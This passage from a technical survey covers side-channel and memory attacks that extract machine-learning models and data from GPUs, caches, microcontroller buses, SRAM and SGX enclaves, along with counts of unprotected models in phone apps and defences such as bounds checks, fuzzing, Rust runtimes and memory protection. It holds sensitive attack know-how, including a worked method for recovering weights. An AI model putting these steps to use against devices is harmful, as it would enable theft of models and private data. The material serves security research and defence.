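The Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination entries describe the position in January 2024. AMD's repair took much longer. The July 2025 revision of its bulletin, *GPU Memory Leaks*, still gave October 2025 as the target for some Windows drivers. According to the bulletin, the new mode stops programs from running in parallel on the GPU and clears registers between them, but an administrator has to switch it on, and it can slow the GPU down.

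The scratchpad also has to be cleared before another program can run. One open-source driver for AMD GPUs already cleared it, but as a separate job after each function, so a spy program could run between the function and the clearing job.

AMD has since dealt with similar leaks at other memory levels. *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* concerns leftover pixel data in registers, and *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* concerns leftover data in global memory. Linux fixed the global memory leak in kernel version 6.10.

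### Delays in shared caches

An attacker can also learn about a program's memory without reading any of it. Programs on one processor usually share at least one cache, and reading from a cache is much faster than fetching from DRAM. In Prime+Probe, a spy program fills part of the cache with its own data, lets the victim run, and then times a second read of that data. A slow read means the victim used memory that maps to the same part of the cache. Flush+Reload works on memory that both programs share, such as the code of a common library. The spy program removes a piece of that code from the cache, waits, and times how long it takes to read it back. A fast read means the victim used the code in the meantime.

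Both techniques show roughly which addresses the victim used and when, which can be enough to recover a network's structure. Mohammadi and colleagues describe Cache Telepathy, an attack that combined the two techniques against the image models VGG-16 and ResNet-50 while they used two common matrix multiplication libraries. These libraries split a large multiplication into blocks, so the number of times each piece of code runs depends on the sizes of the matrices, which depend on the layer's dimensions. The attacker learns much the same as from probing an external memory bus, but only needs to run a program on the same processor.

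On Arm phones, similar attacks have targeted cryptographic keys. Arm's TrustZone divides a processor into a normal world, which runs Android, and a secure world for sensitive code. *Software-based Microarchitectural Attacks* (2017) describes a Prime+Probe attack on an Alcatel phone that could detect whether the secure world was using a valid key. Samsung's Galaxy S6 emptied the cache at each switch between worlds, but the attack still worked if the spy program ran at the same time as the secure code. In *Load-Step*, attackers who controlled the phone's kernel repeatedly interrupted the secure code and recovered a complete RSA key in 7.5 seconds. Although neither experiment involved a neural network, they suggest that moving a model into the secure world would stop attackers from reading its weights directly, but not from observing which memory it uses.

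### Delays on a microcontroller's bus

Most microcontrollers have one core and small caches or none, so researchers long considered timing attacks of this kind unlikely. In *BUSted!!! Microarchitectural Side-Channel Attacks on the MCU Bus Interconnect*, Rodrigues, Oliveira and Pinto (2024) used the chip's internal bus instead.

The processor and the DMA controller reach SRAM over a shared bus. If both need the same memory bank in the same clock cycle, one has to wait. The attacker sets up a DMA transfer and a timer in advance, and both keep running while the victim's code occupies the processor. A transfer that takes longer than usual shows that the victim was using that memory bank at that moment. The attacker then compares the delays with patterns recorded earlier in a laboratory.

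In *BUSted Second Stop!*, Barbosa, Rodrigues and colleagues attacked a smart lock application rather than a neural network, running in the secure world of two microcontrollers, a Cortex-M23 and a Cortex-M33. The attacker needed to control code in the normal world, including its timers and DMA, but did not need physical access to the device.

The original method measured only one clock cycle each time the victim ran, so recording the patterns for a long program took many runs. Barbosa and colleagues measured how quickly this became impractical on two microcontrollers:

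| Program | Clock cycles, Cortex-M4 | Time to record one pattern, Cortex-M4 | Time to record one pattern, Cortex-M33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart lock | 2,637 | 39 milliseconds | 508 milliseconds |
| AES encryption | 41,476 | 16 seconds | 30 seconds |
| RSA encryption | 81.9 million | 432 days (estimated) | 14 years (estimated) |

A neural network often needs millions of cycles for one inference, so it would be closer to the last row than the first. Barbosa and colleagues made the recording faster by interrupting the victim many times in a single run. They got different patterns for different messages encrypted with AES, but did not recover a key.

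In *M-Step*, Rodrigues, Bognar and colleagues (2026) ran code in a microcontroller's secure world one instruction at a time. They recovered complete RSA keys from Arm's Mbed TLS library after watching it run once. Their *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix* (2026) identifies the chip as an STM32L552 with a Cortex-M33 core and shows that its instruction cache, its bus and the time it takes to divide numbers can leak information.

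Manufacturers do not regard such attacks as failures of the protection they promised. STMicroelectronics says the bus attack affects only applications whose sequence of instructions or memory accesses depends on a secret, and that the company claims no protection against this attack. Arm replied that the attack did not show a failure of its architecture's protections, according to Computing's trade-press report *Arm*.

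STMicroelectronics' condition matters for AI because most layers of an image network read and write the same addresses in the same order for every input. Delays on the bus would therefore probably reveal the model's structure but little about its weights or the picture. Code that takes a different path for different values is more exposed, and some activation functions (the functions a network applies to each neuron's result, such as ReLU) work this way. The doorbell's STM32F746 has no TrustZone, so malicious code in its firmware could read the arena directly, without measuring delays, unless memory protection blocked it.

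### SRAM that stays powered during a restart

Cooling DRAM preserves its data long enough after a power cut to copy it, but this does not work on SRAM. In *SRAM Has No Chill* (2025, updated from a 2022 paper), Mahmod and Hicks cooled a Raspberry Pi 4 to −40 °C and briefly cut the power. About half the bits in its SRAM cache were wrong afterwards, which is no better than guessing.

The Volt Boot attack keeps a device's SRAM powered while the rest of the device shuts down and restarts. Modern chips supply power to different parts through separate pins, partly to save energy. An attacker can therefore use an external power supply to hold the voltage steady for the part that contains the SRAM, which preserves its contents. The attacker then starts the device with different software and copies the memory. Code that erases memory during a normal shutdown does not prevent this, because a sudden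 power cut stops it from running.

| Memory | Device | Data recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 caches, with a simple program and no operating system | Raspberry Pi 3 and 4 | All |
| Level 1 data cache, under Linux | Raspberry Pi 4 | At least 99.8% of arrays up to half the cache's size; 86–92% of an array as large as the cache |
| Registers used for processing several numbers at once | Raspberry Pi 3 and 4 | All |
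| 128 KB of on-chip RAM | NXP i.MX53 board | All but 2.7% |
| Level 2 cache | Raspberry Pi 3 and 4 | None, because start-up code overwrites it |

Under Linux, other programs had displaced most of the missing data from the cache before the attack. On the i.MX53, the chip's start-up code had overwritten part of the RAM.

Mahmod and Hicks used four copies of a picture as the data in the i.MX53's RAM, which is similar to what a camera's input buffer would hold. They did not test a neural network. The doorbell's 64,512-byte arena would fit in that RAM, so an attacker could probably recover much of it, including the layer 2 output that stays there between visitors. The detector's 325 KB of weights would not fit. From a Raspberry Pi's cache, an attacker could recover at most a small, recently used part of a model.

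Volt Boot has not been shown on a Cortex-M microcontroller, although the i.MX53 starts up in much the same way as one. The attacker needs physical access to a device with separate power supplies for the processor and its memory, and must be able to run other software on it or connect a debugger. A device can block the attack by accepting only signed software or by clearing its SRAM in hardware at start-up, though Mahmod and Hicks found such clearing to be uncommon. They also expected memory that TrustZone marks as secure to be safe from the attack.

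Even that memory is vulnerable to a slower attack. SRAM cells age slightly differently depending on the values they hold, which affects the values they show at power-up. *UnTrustZone* describes how an attacker can speed up this ageing and then read the traces. The experiments recovered an encryption key and firmware that TrustZone was protecting.

### Weights recovered from an Intel enclave

Enclaves are meant to protect a program even from an attacker who controls the operating system. In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) recovered weights from a model inside an enclave without reading the enclave's memory. They ran TFLM in Intel SGX, an enclave technology that Intel now offers mainly on server processors. They chose this microcontroller library because it needs few operating system services, which makes it easy to run in an enclave.

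SGX encrypts the enclave's memory, but the operating system still decides when the enclave runs and manages its page tables. An attacker who controls the operating system can use a tool called SGX-Step to interrupt the enclave after every instruction and check which 4 KB page of memory it has just used. This shows how many instructions the program runs on each page, but not the data it processes.

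The attacker can use that count to tell which range x falls into when an activation function calculates an exponential, e^x, as many do. For very large or very negative x, the standard code skips the calculation. In the version for SGX, the code runs 17 instructions if x is above 88.72168, where the result is too large to store, and 18 if x is below about −103.97, where the result is effectively zero. Values in between take longer.

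For a neuron with one input i, a weight w and a bias b, the value passed to the function is wi + b. Suppose the attacker increases i and finds that the early return for large values begins at i = 177.04, then decreases it and finds that the one for small values begins at i = −208.34. This gives two equations:

177.04w + b = 88.72

−208.34w + b = −103.97

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 385.38w = 192.69, so w = 0.5 and b = 0.2. Because these thresholds are not zero, the attacker can recover the actual values, whereas the attack on accelerators that skip zeros found only ratios.

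The main test used a network that predicts insurance costs. Its first layer has 100 neurons, each with 11 inputs, so every neuron has 11 weights and a bias to find. The attacker needs 12 equations for each neuron, and finds each one with a binary search that runs the model once per step. More steps give more precise weights:

| Search steps | Runs for the whole layer | Average error | Largest error |
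|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12,000 | 2.8 | 786 |
| 20 | 24,000 | 0.008 | 4.5 |
| 25 | 30,000 | 0.0005 | 0.26 |
| 55 | 66,000 | 0.0004 | 0.15 |

The number of runs is 12 × 100 × the number of steps, not counting a short calibration that finds the sign of each weight and a sensible starting point. Spielman and colleagues report an average error of less than 1% at 20 steps. A few parameters were still far off, which they attribute to rounding problems, perhaps with very small weights. Adding three more equations per neuron reduced the largest error at 25 steps by 28%.

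An earlier method of copying models using only their inputs and outputs needs about 100 queries per parameter. The enclave attack needs about 20, and the attacker doesn't have to see the model's outputs. A sample log records 1,439 runs in 953 seconds. At that rate, 24,000 runs would take about four and a half hours.

Deeper layers were much harder to recover. A second network, which multiplies two numbers, used the sigmoid function, whose output always lies between 0 and 1. The attack recovered the first layer by exploiting a similar early return in TensorFlow Lite's own sigmoid code. But the attacker can reach the second layer only through the first, whose small outputs rarely push a second-layer neuron past a useful threshold. Spielman and colleagues found 35 crossing points for one second-layer neuron, more than enough for its five unknowns, but could not solve the equations because they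 did not know the signs.

The researchers also examined how other software calculates these functions. TFLM's exponential, sigmoid and softmax functions all had execution paths that depended on the data, whether TFLM used SGX's mathematical library or the usual Linux one. PyTorch's sigmoid did too. TFLM's ReLU was safe with the compiler's usual settings but leaked when the researchers turned optimisation off, so a developer could make it unsafe by changing a compiler setting.

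### From SGX to a microcontroller

The enclave result does not carry over directly to microcontrollers, although enclaves and microcontrollers can both run TFLM. SGX-Step relies on page tables, which microcontrollers do not have. M-Step has since partly removed this obstacle on the Cortex-M33 by using variations in the processor's interrupt response time. It recovered RSA keys, but nobody has yet combined it with the attack on activation functions to recover a network's weights.

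The attack's success depends on the model as well as the chip. The attack feeds the network numbers large enough to cross a threshold, such as 1,000 or 10,000. A camera supplies pixel values from 0 to 255, and models for microcontrollers often convert these to 8-bit integers. Spielman and colleagues expect that limiting or converting inputs like this would prevent the fast search and might leave only a slower one that recovers some of the weights. Image networks also commonly use ReLU, which did not leak under normal settings. A sensor model that accepts unrestricted floating-point numbers and uses sigmoid would be a better target.

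The time an activation function takes to run on a microcontroller can reveal which function a model uses. In *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026) timed ReLU, sigmoid and tanh on a Cortex-M4. They could tell the three apart by comparing the times with reference measurements, even after adding random delays to hide the differences. This identifies part of the model's structure but not its weights. It also requires timing the activation functions separately, which is harder than timing a whole inference.

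### What each attack recovers, and from where

The attacks differ most in the access they require. A phone app could read data left in scratchpad memory, while the enclave attack needs full control of the operating system and thousands of chosen inputs. BarraCUDA (2025) recovers weights from edge GPUs through their electromagnetic emissions. It belongs in a separate category because it exploits leakage from the computation rather than from the contents of memory.

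| Attack | Memory level | Access needed | Data recovered | Neural network tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeftoverLocals | GPU scratchpad | A program on the same GPU | A chatbot's replies and some weights | Yes, on a desktop GPU |
| Cache Telepathy | Processor cache | A program on the same processor | Model structure | Yes, on a shared processor |
| BUSted | Microcontroller SRAM, through bus delays | Code in the normal world | A smart lock's secret | No |
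| M-Step | Microcontroller's secure world, through instruction timing | Control of the normal world | RSA keys | No |
| Volt Boot | Caches, registers and on-chip RAM | The device in hand, and a way to run other software or a debugger | Memory contents, with few or no errors | No |
| SGX enclave attack | Enclave memory, through page accesses | Control of the operating system and the model's inputs | First-layer weights and biases | Yes, on an Intel processor |

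## Surveys of threats and of models in shipped products

Some surveys collect published attacks and rate how much damage each could do. Others take finished products apart and count how many leave their models readable. Both kinds are needed to learn how common a weakness is and how much harm it does.

### Severity ratings for microcontrollers

For their 2024 survey, Huckelberry and colleagues found about 347 papers from 2015 to 2023 on machine learning for microcontrollers, but only 9 on its security. They rated 11 attacks with the formula used for severity scores in CVE entries. Memory extraction, in which an attacker reads a device's memory through a debug port or similar connection, scored 4.6. Memory flashing, in which the attacker overwrites the firmware or the model, scored 6.1. Both scores are for an attacker with physical access to the device.

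That assumption has a large effect on the score. For memory extraction, the formula gives 3.60 points for a serious loss of confidentiality, adds 4.57 times a weight for the attacker's position, and rounds the total up to one decimal place. The table applies the formula to four positions, with everything else unchanged.

| Attacker's position | Weight | Points added | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
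| Holding the device | 0.20 | 0.91 | 4.6 | Medium |
| Already running a program on the device | 0.55 | 2.52 | 6.2 | Medium |
| On the same local network | 0.62 | 2.84 | 6.5 | Medium |
| Anywhere on a wider network | 0.85 | 3.89 | 7.5 | High |

Huckelberry and colleagues gave a score of 6.5 to eavesdropping on a device's network traffic, which differs from memory extraction only in the attacker's position. Some products may allow both attacks. Minerva, one of the systems they examined, updates small devices by sending firmware unencrypted and checks only for transmission errors. Someone on the same network could therefore copy a model during an update without touching the device.

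The formula ignores how many devices share a secret, so copying model weights that are the same in every doorbell scores no higher than copying one household's pictures. One published score also appears to be wrong. The survey gives 7.5 (high) for an attacker who alters a device's messages in transit, but the inputs listed beside that score produce 6.8 (medium).

None of the 11 attacks is a buffer overflow. Huckelberry and colleagues thought remote attackers would most likely use a device's communications or its model updates, because these devices have no reason to run services open to outsiders. They overlooked the files a device reads, such as those on the memory cards behind the FatFs flaws. The lack of buffer overflows on their list is therefore not evidence that overflows are rare or mild.

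### Surveys that sort attacks by location or access

In a 2025 MIT survey, Lee and colleagues sort attacks on AI accelerators by the hardware they reach. Cold boot attacks, bus probes and Rowhammer target off-chip memory or the wires leading to it. Volt Boot and power measurements target the chip itself. A third group is hardware trojans, malicious circuits added during the chip's design or manufacture.

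This grouping does not show which attacks require physical access. Rowhammer does not require it, and an attacker can sometimes measure a chip's power use remotely through power-monitoring software.

Lee and colleagues also explain why it can be harder to extract secrets from accelerators than from cryptographic chips. Accelerators usually follow a fixed sequence of operations, so timing reveals little about individual values, and they do many calculations at once, which mixes the signals. There is also far more to steal. The doorbell's 325 KB detector is about 20,000 times as long as a 128-bit encryption key. Many attacks therefore target the model's structure instead of every weight. Software flaws are mostly outside the survey's scope, although Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker with full control of the main processor may not need to attack the accelerator.

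Tisha and Guin (2025), in *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories*, group threats by memory technology instead. They warn that sensitive data could become easier to steal if chip makers replace caches with memory that keeps its contents without power. The same would apply to a tensor arena stored in such memory. Layer 2's output, which normally disappears when someone unplugs the doorbell, would still be there when an attacker opened the case.

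*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers models on phones and distinguishes attackers who control the inputs, attackers who can reach the model file, and attackers who can observe the model while it runs. It describes access to the model file as the most practical starting point in many cases, because anyone can install an app on their own phone and examine it. Observing a running model is also practical on one's own phone, but much harder on someone else's.

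Researchers have struggled to reproduce many of the published attacks. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists 25 methods for extracting models, 14 of which rely on indirect evidence such as memory traffic, cache use, timing or power. Only three of the 14 had public code, and Nayan and colleagues reproduced two of them, including DeepSteal, the Rowhammer attack that recovers weights. The other 11 may work as described, but they are hard to test on more devices without their code.

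### Debug ports and raw flash

An attacker who buys a device may not need any of these methods. Huckelberry and colleagues describe a study in which Vasile and others extracted memory from three Amazon products and from devices by Google, LG, Samsung and Asus. There were three main routes:

| Route | What it is | Data an attacker might reach |
|---|---|---|
| UART | A simple serial connection, which on some devices opens a command line | Stored files, and possibly working memory |
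| JTAG or SWD | Ports that engineers use to program and test a chip | All memory, including weights, activations and inputs |
| Raw flash read | Reading the storage chip directly | Stored weights and saved recordings, but not working memory |

Huckelberry and colleagues consider these attacks easy when a manufacturer has treated security as an afterthought. Many microcontrollers have readout locks that can block the debug ports, but a separate storage chip needs other protection. A list of successful extractions cannot show what share of all devices are open to extraction, and it is unclear how many of these products contained AI models.

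### Counting unprotected models in phone apps

Phone apps are much easier to study in large numbers, because researchers can download them without buying or opening devices. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores. They identified model files by their names, folders and accompanying software, and treated a file as encrypted if its contents looked almost random. In *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 62,583 apps between May 2020 and October 2021. They counted a model as unprotected if they could load it with ordinary public software.

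| Measure | Sun and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Apps with models on the device | 1,468 | 568 |
| Apps that left their models unprotected | 602 (41%) | No comparable figure |
| Unprotected models, counting every copy | 4,254 of 6,522 (65%) | 552 of 960 (58%) |
| Unprotected models, counting each distinct model once | 74% in the Chinese stores, 77% on Google Play | 177 of 245 (72%) |
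| Protected apps from which they extracted a model | 18 of 29 (62%) | 13 of 70 (19%) |

Sun and colleagues printed 77% for the second measure of unprotected models and 66% for extraction, but their own counts give 65% and 62%.

The share of unprotected models is higher when each distinct model is counted once, because a few companies sell encrypted models to many apps. In the sample collected by Deng and colleagues, four models from the Chinese companies SenseTime and Megvii account for 216 of the 960 copies. Counting every copy gives a better estimate of how many apps expose a model, while counting distinct models shows how many developers' work is exposed. About three-quarters of distinct models had no protection in both studies.

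An earlier study supports this. According to Nayan and colleagues, Xu and others extracted 211 models from 16,500 apps in 2019 and found that only 19.2% were encrypted. Another 39.2% were obfuscated, for example with meaningless layer names, which makes a model harder to understand but does not stop anyone from copying and running it.

### Encrypted models in working memory

Like the Raspberry Pi in the cold boot experiment, an app with an encrypted model has to decrypt it before use. Sun and colleagues ran apps on their own phones and used a tool to detect the decrypted copy. In 12 of the 15 cases they list in detail, they captured the model just before the app released the memory holding it. The apps had not erased the model first, so all of it was still in RAM.

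Sun and colleagues selected 82 apps but got the AI feature to run in only 29, and their 62% success rate covers only those 29. Some apps would not install, and others required a local phone number or bank account. If the other 53 apps count as failures, the rate falls to 22%, close to the 19% that Deng and colleagues reported. The two rates are still not strictly comparable, since Deng and colleagues attributed most of their failures to encryption and obfuscation. Their success rate was also higher for distinct models, of which they extracted 27 of 60.

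Later papers often drop these details. *NeuroDeX* (2025), for example, repeats the 66% figure as the share of protected apps whose models can be extracted, without mentioning that it comes from 29 apps. A safer conclusion is that researchers using fairly simple tools recovered about a fifth of the encrypted models they tried, and a considerably larger share when they could get the app to run its model. Sun and colleagues limited themselves to two hours per app, so an attacker with more time, and an account at the bank whose app is being attacked, might recover more.

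DeMistify, an automated tool by Ren and others, has since produced a higher figure. It successfully reused models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, or 83%, according to the review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026). It also works out how an app prepares inputs for its model, so an attacker can use the copied model. The total appears to include unprotected models, so the 83% is not a success rate against encryption.

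### Devices and models missing from the counts

Of the 1,468 AI apps in Sun and colleagues' sample, 1,131 came from a single Chinese store, 360 Mobile Assistant. Only 34% of the AI apps there left their models unprotected, compared with 74% on Google Play. The overall figure of 41% therefore depends heavily on how many apps came from each store. Face recognition and identity checks for loans were also common in the sample, and companies that sell such models have strong reasons to encrypt them.

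In a test on 219 apps known to contain models, the tool that Sun and colleagues used missed 30, which ran on less common AI software. They also found 109 apps that had AI software but no model, apparently because these apps download the model later. Both studies concentrated on popular or recently updated apps, so they provide little information about old apps that nobody maintains.

These counts are at least five years old, cover only Android, and predate the spread of language models on phones. *TZ-LLM* (2025), which proposes protecting language models with TrustZone, still cites an earlier study for its statement that most apps leave their models completely unprotected. That statement is consistent with the counts of distinct models, but 59% of the AI apps that Sun and colleagues found did encrypt their models. It is also weak evidence about language models, which are far larger than the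 face and document models in these samples. The largest extracted model that Sun and colleagues list was 20 MB, while an 8-billion-parameter language model stored at 8 bits per weight takes about 8 GB.

Doorbells, earbuds and factory sensors are missing too. Their firmware is often harder to obtain than an app, and a sample of published firmware would leave out manufacturers that keep theirs private. The phone percentages therefore cannot serve as estimates for microcontrollers.

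### When a readable model does harm

Many developers never intended their models to be secret. Deng and colleagues found 31 apps that used MTCNN, a well-known face detector, and noted that developers like to use models from public libraries. An attacker gains almost nothing by extracting an unmodified public model from an app, but the model still counts as unprotected. None of the percentages in the table separates public models from private ones, so they overstate how much valuable work is at risk by an unknown amount.

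Model theft clearly harms some makers. Sun and colleagues cite prices of $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence to use one company's face recognition software offline, which a competitor with a stolen copy could avoid paying. A private version of a public model may also be worth protecting, because the data used to train it can be expensive or sensitive. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies whose apps had leaked models, and five replied. One expected that determined users might eventually get some of the model's data, but did not think they could make practical use of it.

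The harm may fall on users instead of the maker. Sun and colleagues found 872 AI apps with models for liveness detection, which checks that a camera is pointed at a real person instead of a photograph. Someone who can study such a model in private is more likely to find images that fool it, and can use those images against every app that shares the model. The most widely shared liveness model was in 81 apps.

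Deng and colleagues tested how easily 245 distinct models could be fooled. They counted an attack as successful if it produced adversarial images from at least 80% of their samples. Standard attack software worked immediately on only 16 models. After the researchers worked out what kind of input each model expected, the total rose to 116, made up of 96 of the 177 unprotected models (54%) and 20 of the other 68 (29%). Encryption may explain part of the difference, but the two groups also contained different models, and the researchers had to use weaker attacks on those they could not extract.

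Even a public model needs protection against changes. A bank that uses a free face detector may not mind if customers copy it, but an attacker could replace it with a version that accepts the wrong face. Deng and colleagues found only three cases in which an app checked its model for changes. Changing the model on one's own phone is much easier than changing it on a victim's, and Huang and colleagues warn against treating success at the first as proof that the second is possible.

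The person detector in the doorbell example comes from a public benchmark, so a copy of its weights would be worth very little. If someone extracted the doorbell's memory, the greater risk to the household would be the loss of the picture left in the frame buffer and any network password stored in flash. The surveys of phone apps count only models, so they do not measure this kind of exposure.

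## Tests of measures that stop or contain out-of-bounds access

Most reported overflows begin with a size that the software never checked, so checking sizes in the code that reads the file, before it allocates any memory, stops them with the least overhead. Hardware can limit the damage when a check is missing, but several kinds of hardware protection treat the whole tensor arena as a single block. Published tests mostly measure speed and memory use, and few include an attack, so there is better evidence on the overhead of these measures than on how well they work.

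### Checking sizes and offsets

A loader can check whether a multiplication will wrap around before doing it. It divides the largest value the variable can hold by one factor, and rejects the file if the other factor is larger than the result. For the 65,536 × 65,537 tensor in the Arm NN example, 4,294,967,295 ÷ 65,536 rounds down to 65,535. Since 65,537 is larger, the loader rejects the file. Using a wider variable only raises the limit, and ExecuTorch's size calculation wrapped around even in 64 bits.

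An offset plus a size can also wrap round, so it is safer to check that the offset lies within the block and then compare the size with the remaining space. If a model file puts layer 4's 9,216-byte output at offset 60,000 of the doorbell's 64,512-byte activation area, only 4,512 bytes remain, so the loader should refuse the plan.

A plan can pass this test and still corrupt data. If the file puts layer 3's 36,864-byte output at offset 20,000, the output ends at byte 56,863, inside the arena. But layer 3's input starts at byte 46,080, so the layer would overwrite part of its input while still reading it. A loader that accepts memory plans from outside therefore has to compare the buffers' lifetimes as well as their positions.

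These checks protect weights, activations and inputs from malformed model files. They take little time because they run once, at loading. Layers that calculate a position from their input data, such as a table lookup, need another check at every inference. Programmers can also get a check wrong, as with the reversed comparison in ExecuTorch.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing can find missing checks before release, so it adds no runtime overhead to the finished device. It found more than half of the flaws in the ExecuTorch audit. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) applied it to the GPU code of larger frameworks, varying the parameters of individual operations instead of generating whole models. It found 13 previously unknown bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, most of them memory errors that produced no visible failure. These bugs make it more plausible that real frameworks contain overflows like the one Guo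 and colleagues planted, although not every memory error is exploitable.

*Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis, 2026) presents a public fuzzer for CUDA programs. The fuzzer is coverage-guided, meaning it keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and builds further tests from them.

A fuzzer cannot find flaws in code it never reaches, and even several days of fuzzing missed the FatFs flaws in 2017. A fuzzer will also miss an overflow into another valid buffer if the program carries on normally and no other tool detects the bad write.

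### Inference runtimes in Rust

Rust's compiler prevents many memory errors by tracking which part of the program owns each piece of memory. Where the compiler cannot verify in advance that an index is valid, it adds a check that stops the program before an out-of-bounds write.

*MicroFlow* uses Rust for the whole inference engine. It converts the model into code on the developer's computer, so the device has no model loader for a malicious file to attack, but changing the model means rebuilding the firmware. Each layer takes ownership of its input and releases it when finished, so an application that used the input image after the first layer had released it would not compile.

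MicroFlow keeps its working data on the stack. On Arm's Cortex-M chips, a stack that grows too large can overwrite the program's static variables. MicroFlow uses a tool called flip-link to place the stack below those variables, so an overflowing stack reaches the end of RAM and triggers a hardware exception instead. This protection works only on Cortex-M.

The tests compared MicroFlow with TFLM on a person detector much like the doorbell's, but with greyscale images. MicroFlow used over 15% less memory and was about as accurate, but it ran about 6% slower. TFLM was faster because it used layer code that the chip's manufacturer had optimised. Such code is usually in C, so adopting it in MicroFlow would bring back some of the risk of out-of-bounds access. MicroFlow supports only eight types of layer. The tests did not include malformed inputs or attacks.

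*Ariel-ML* (Huang, Schleiser and colleagues, 2026) combines an operating system written in Rust with IREE, an inference runtime written in C. IREE also compiles each layer to machine code in advance. Rust's compiler checks neither the runtime nor the compiled layers, and on a microcontroller an overflow in either could reach the Rust program's data.

The table shows the results for MCUNet, a small image model, on a Cortex-M4 with 256 KB of RAM. RIOT is an operating system written in C.

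| System | Time per inference | RAM | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIOT-ML, with a different model compiler | 1,682 ms | 148 KB | 484 KB |
| RIOT with IREE | 991 ms | 160 KB | 703 KB |
| Ariel-ML, Rust with IREE | 982 ms | 176 KB | 676 KB |

Almost all the speed gain came from IREE. Comparing the last two rows gives a rough estimate of the effect of Rust itself, which was about 10% more RAM and slightly less flash. On LeNet-5, a much smaller model, the difference in RAM was about 50%. Huang and colleagues checked that the models gave correct results but did not test security.

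A Rust program can call C code only from sections marked `unsafe`, where the programmer is responsible for memory safety. If the program passes a C function an 18,432-byte buffer but gives its size as 36,864 bytes, the function can overflow it. *A Mixed-Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* (2024) notes that calling other languages is a common reason for unsafe code, and that most Rust development tools don't support such calls. *Rust for Embedded Systems* (2023) found that existing methods of isolating unsafe code don't work on embedded systems, and that tools for finding flaws perform poorly on embedded Rust software.

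Hardware can also bypass the compiler's checks. Rust can ensure that only one part of a program controls the camera interface, but it cannot check the DMA controller's writes. If a driver sets the wrong transfer length, camera data can overwrite memory that Rust's rules are meant to protect.

Many manufacturers will not rewrite their software. Amar et al. (2025), who designed an operating system for small devices, think rewriting is often impractical for products that must be cheap. Hardware protection is attractive partly because it can work with existing C code.

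### Memory protection on microcontrollers

A memory protection unit (MPU) checks each memory access by the processor against a short list of regions and their permissions. If an access isn't permitted, the processor interrupts the current program and runs an error handler.

Suppose the doorbell's arena takes 98,304 bytes. The activations occupy bytes 0–64,511, and the tail, which holds pointers and layer records, fills the rest. The firmware lets the inference code write to the whole arena but not to the memory just after it. The last column shows the effect of also making the tail read-only during inference.

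| Faulty access | Memory affected | One region around the arena | Tail read-only as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a 100×100 image | Layer 1's output | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Sending 30,000 bytes instead of the 27,648-byte image | Layer 1's output, disclosed | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Writing a 160×160 image | All activations and part of the tail | Not stopped | Stopped at byte 64,512 |
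| Writing a 200×200 image | The whole arena and memory beyond it | Stopped at byte 98,304 | Stopped at byte 64,512 |

With a single region, the 200×200 image overwrites every pointer in the tail before the MPU stops it. This does little harm if the error handler restarts the device, but it could be dangerous if the handler tries to continue. Making the tail read-only is better, but it would not suit every model, because TFLM also keeps data there that some models update between runs.

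Separate regions for each tensor would stop all four accesses, but they are hard to set up. The firmware would have to change the regions before every layer, and the MPU has only a few. On the doorbell's chip, the size of a region must also be a power of two, and neither 18,432 nor 27,648 is one.

Weights are easier to protect than activations because they do not change during use. If a device copies its weights into RAM, the firmware can make the copy read-only once loading has finished. An overflow in code running on the processor then cannot alter them. Activations must stay writable, so an MPU mainly protects them from other parts of the firmware, such as the networking code, and only if those parts run with fewer permissions.

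An MPU does not check the DMA controller either, so an oversized camera frame can pass through every region in the table. RISC-V, an open processor design, has a similar unit for devices, called an IOPMP. Cheng, Markettos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators* that an IOPMP may support fewer than 20 regions because comparing each access with many regions takes a lot of chip area and power.

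### A RISC-V chip without memory protection

RISC-V's equivalent of the MPU, physical memory protection (PMP), is optional. Porsia, Ruospo and Sanchez (2024) tested what can happen without it in *Model theft attack against a tinyML application*. They ran TFLM with a digit-recognition model on X-HEEP, an open-source RISC-V microcontroller. They built the microcontroller on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire to try out a hardware design.

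The researchers added a flaw to the program that receives inputs over a serial cable, so that it copied as many bytes as the sender specified, regardless of the size of the input buffer. An attacker who knew the chip's memory layout could use the overflow to run code that sent the contents of data memory, including the complete model, back over the cable. The attacker needed physical access, and finding the right address took roughly half an hour.

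Porsia and colleagues say that PMP would easily have prevented the theft. Their design runs TFLM in machine mode, which has the highest privileges, and the input program in user mode, which has fewer. PMP then blocks the input program from reading the model. They could not test the design because X-HEEP's processors have neither PMP nor user mode.

The design protects weights from a flaw in the input program, but not from a flaw in TFLM itself. TFLM runs in machine mode, where PMP rules don't apply by default, so a malicious model file that took control of it could read and change everything. Locking a rule until the next restart also applies it to machine mode. Smepmp, an extension from 2021, adds further controls on machine mode (Keshri, Singh and colleagues, 2026, *RISC-V and Machine Learning*).

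Porsia and colleagues also suggest using PMP to stop the processor from running data as code. That would have blocked their attack, but an attacker might still be able to reuse instructions already in the firmware.

### Memory tagging on phones

Phones can divide memory more finely with tagging. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025) describes Arm's version, the Memory Tagging Extension, which gives each block of allocated memory a tag that every pointer to the block must also carry. If the tags differ, the processor can report an error to the operating system. Google's phones have supported tagging since the Pixel 8 in 2023, and Apple introduced its own version with the iPhone 17 in 2025.

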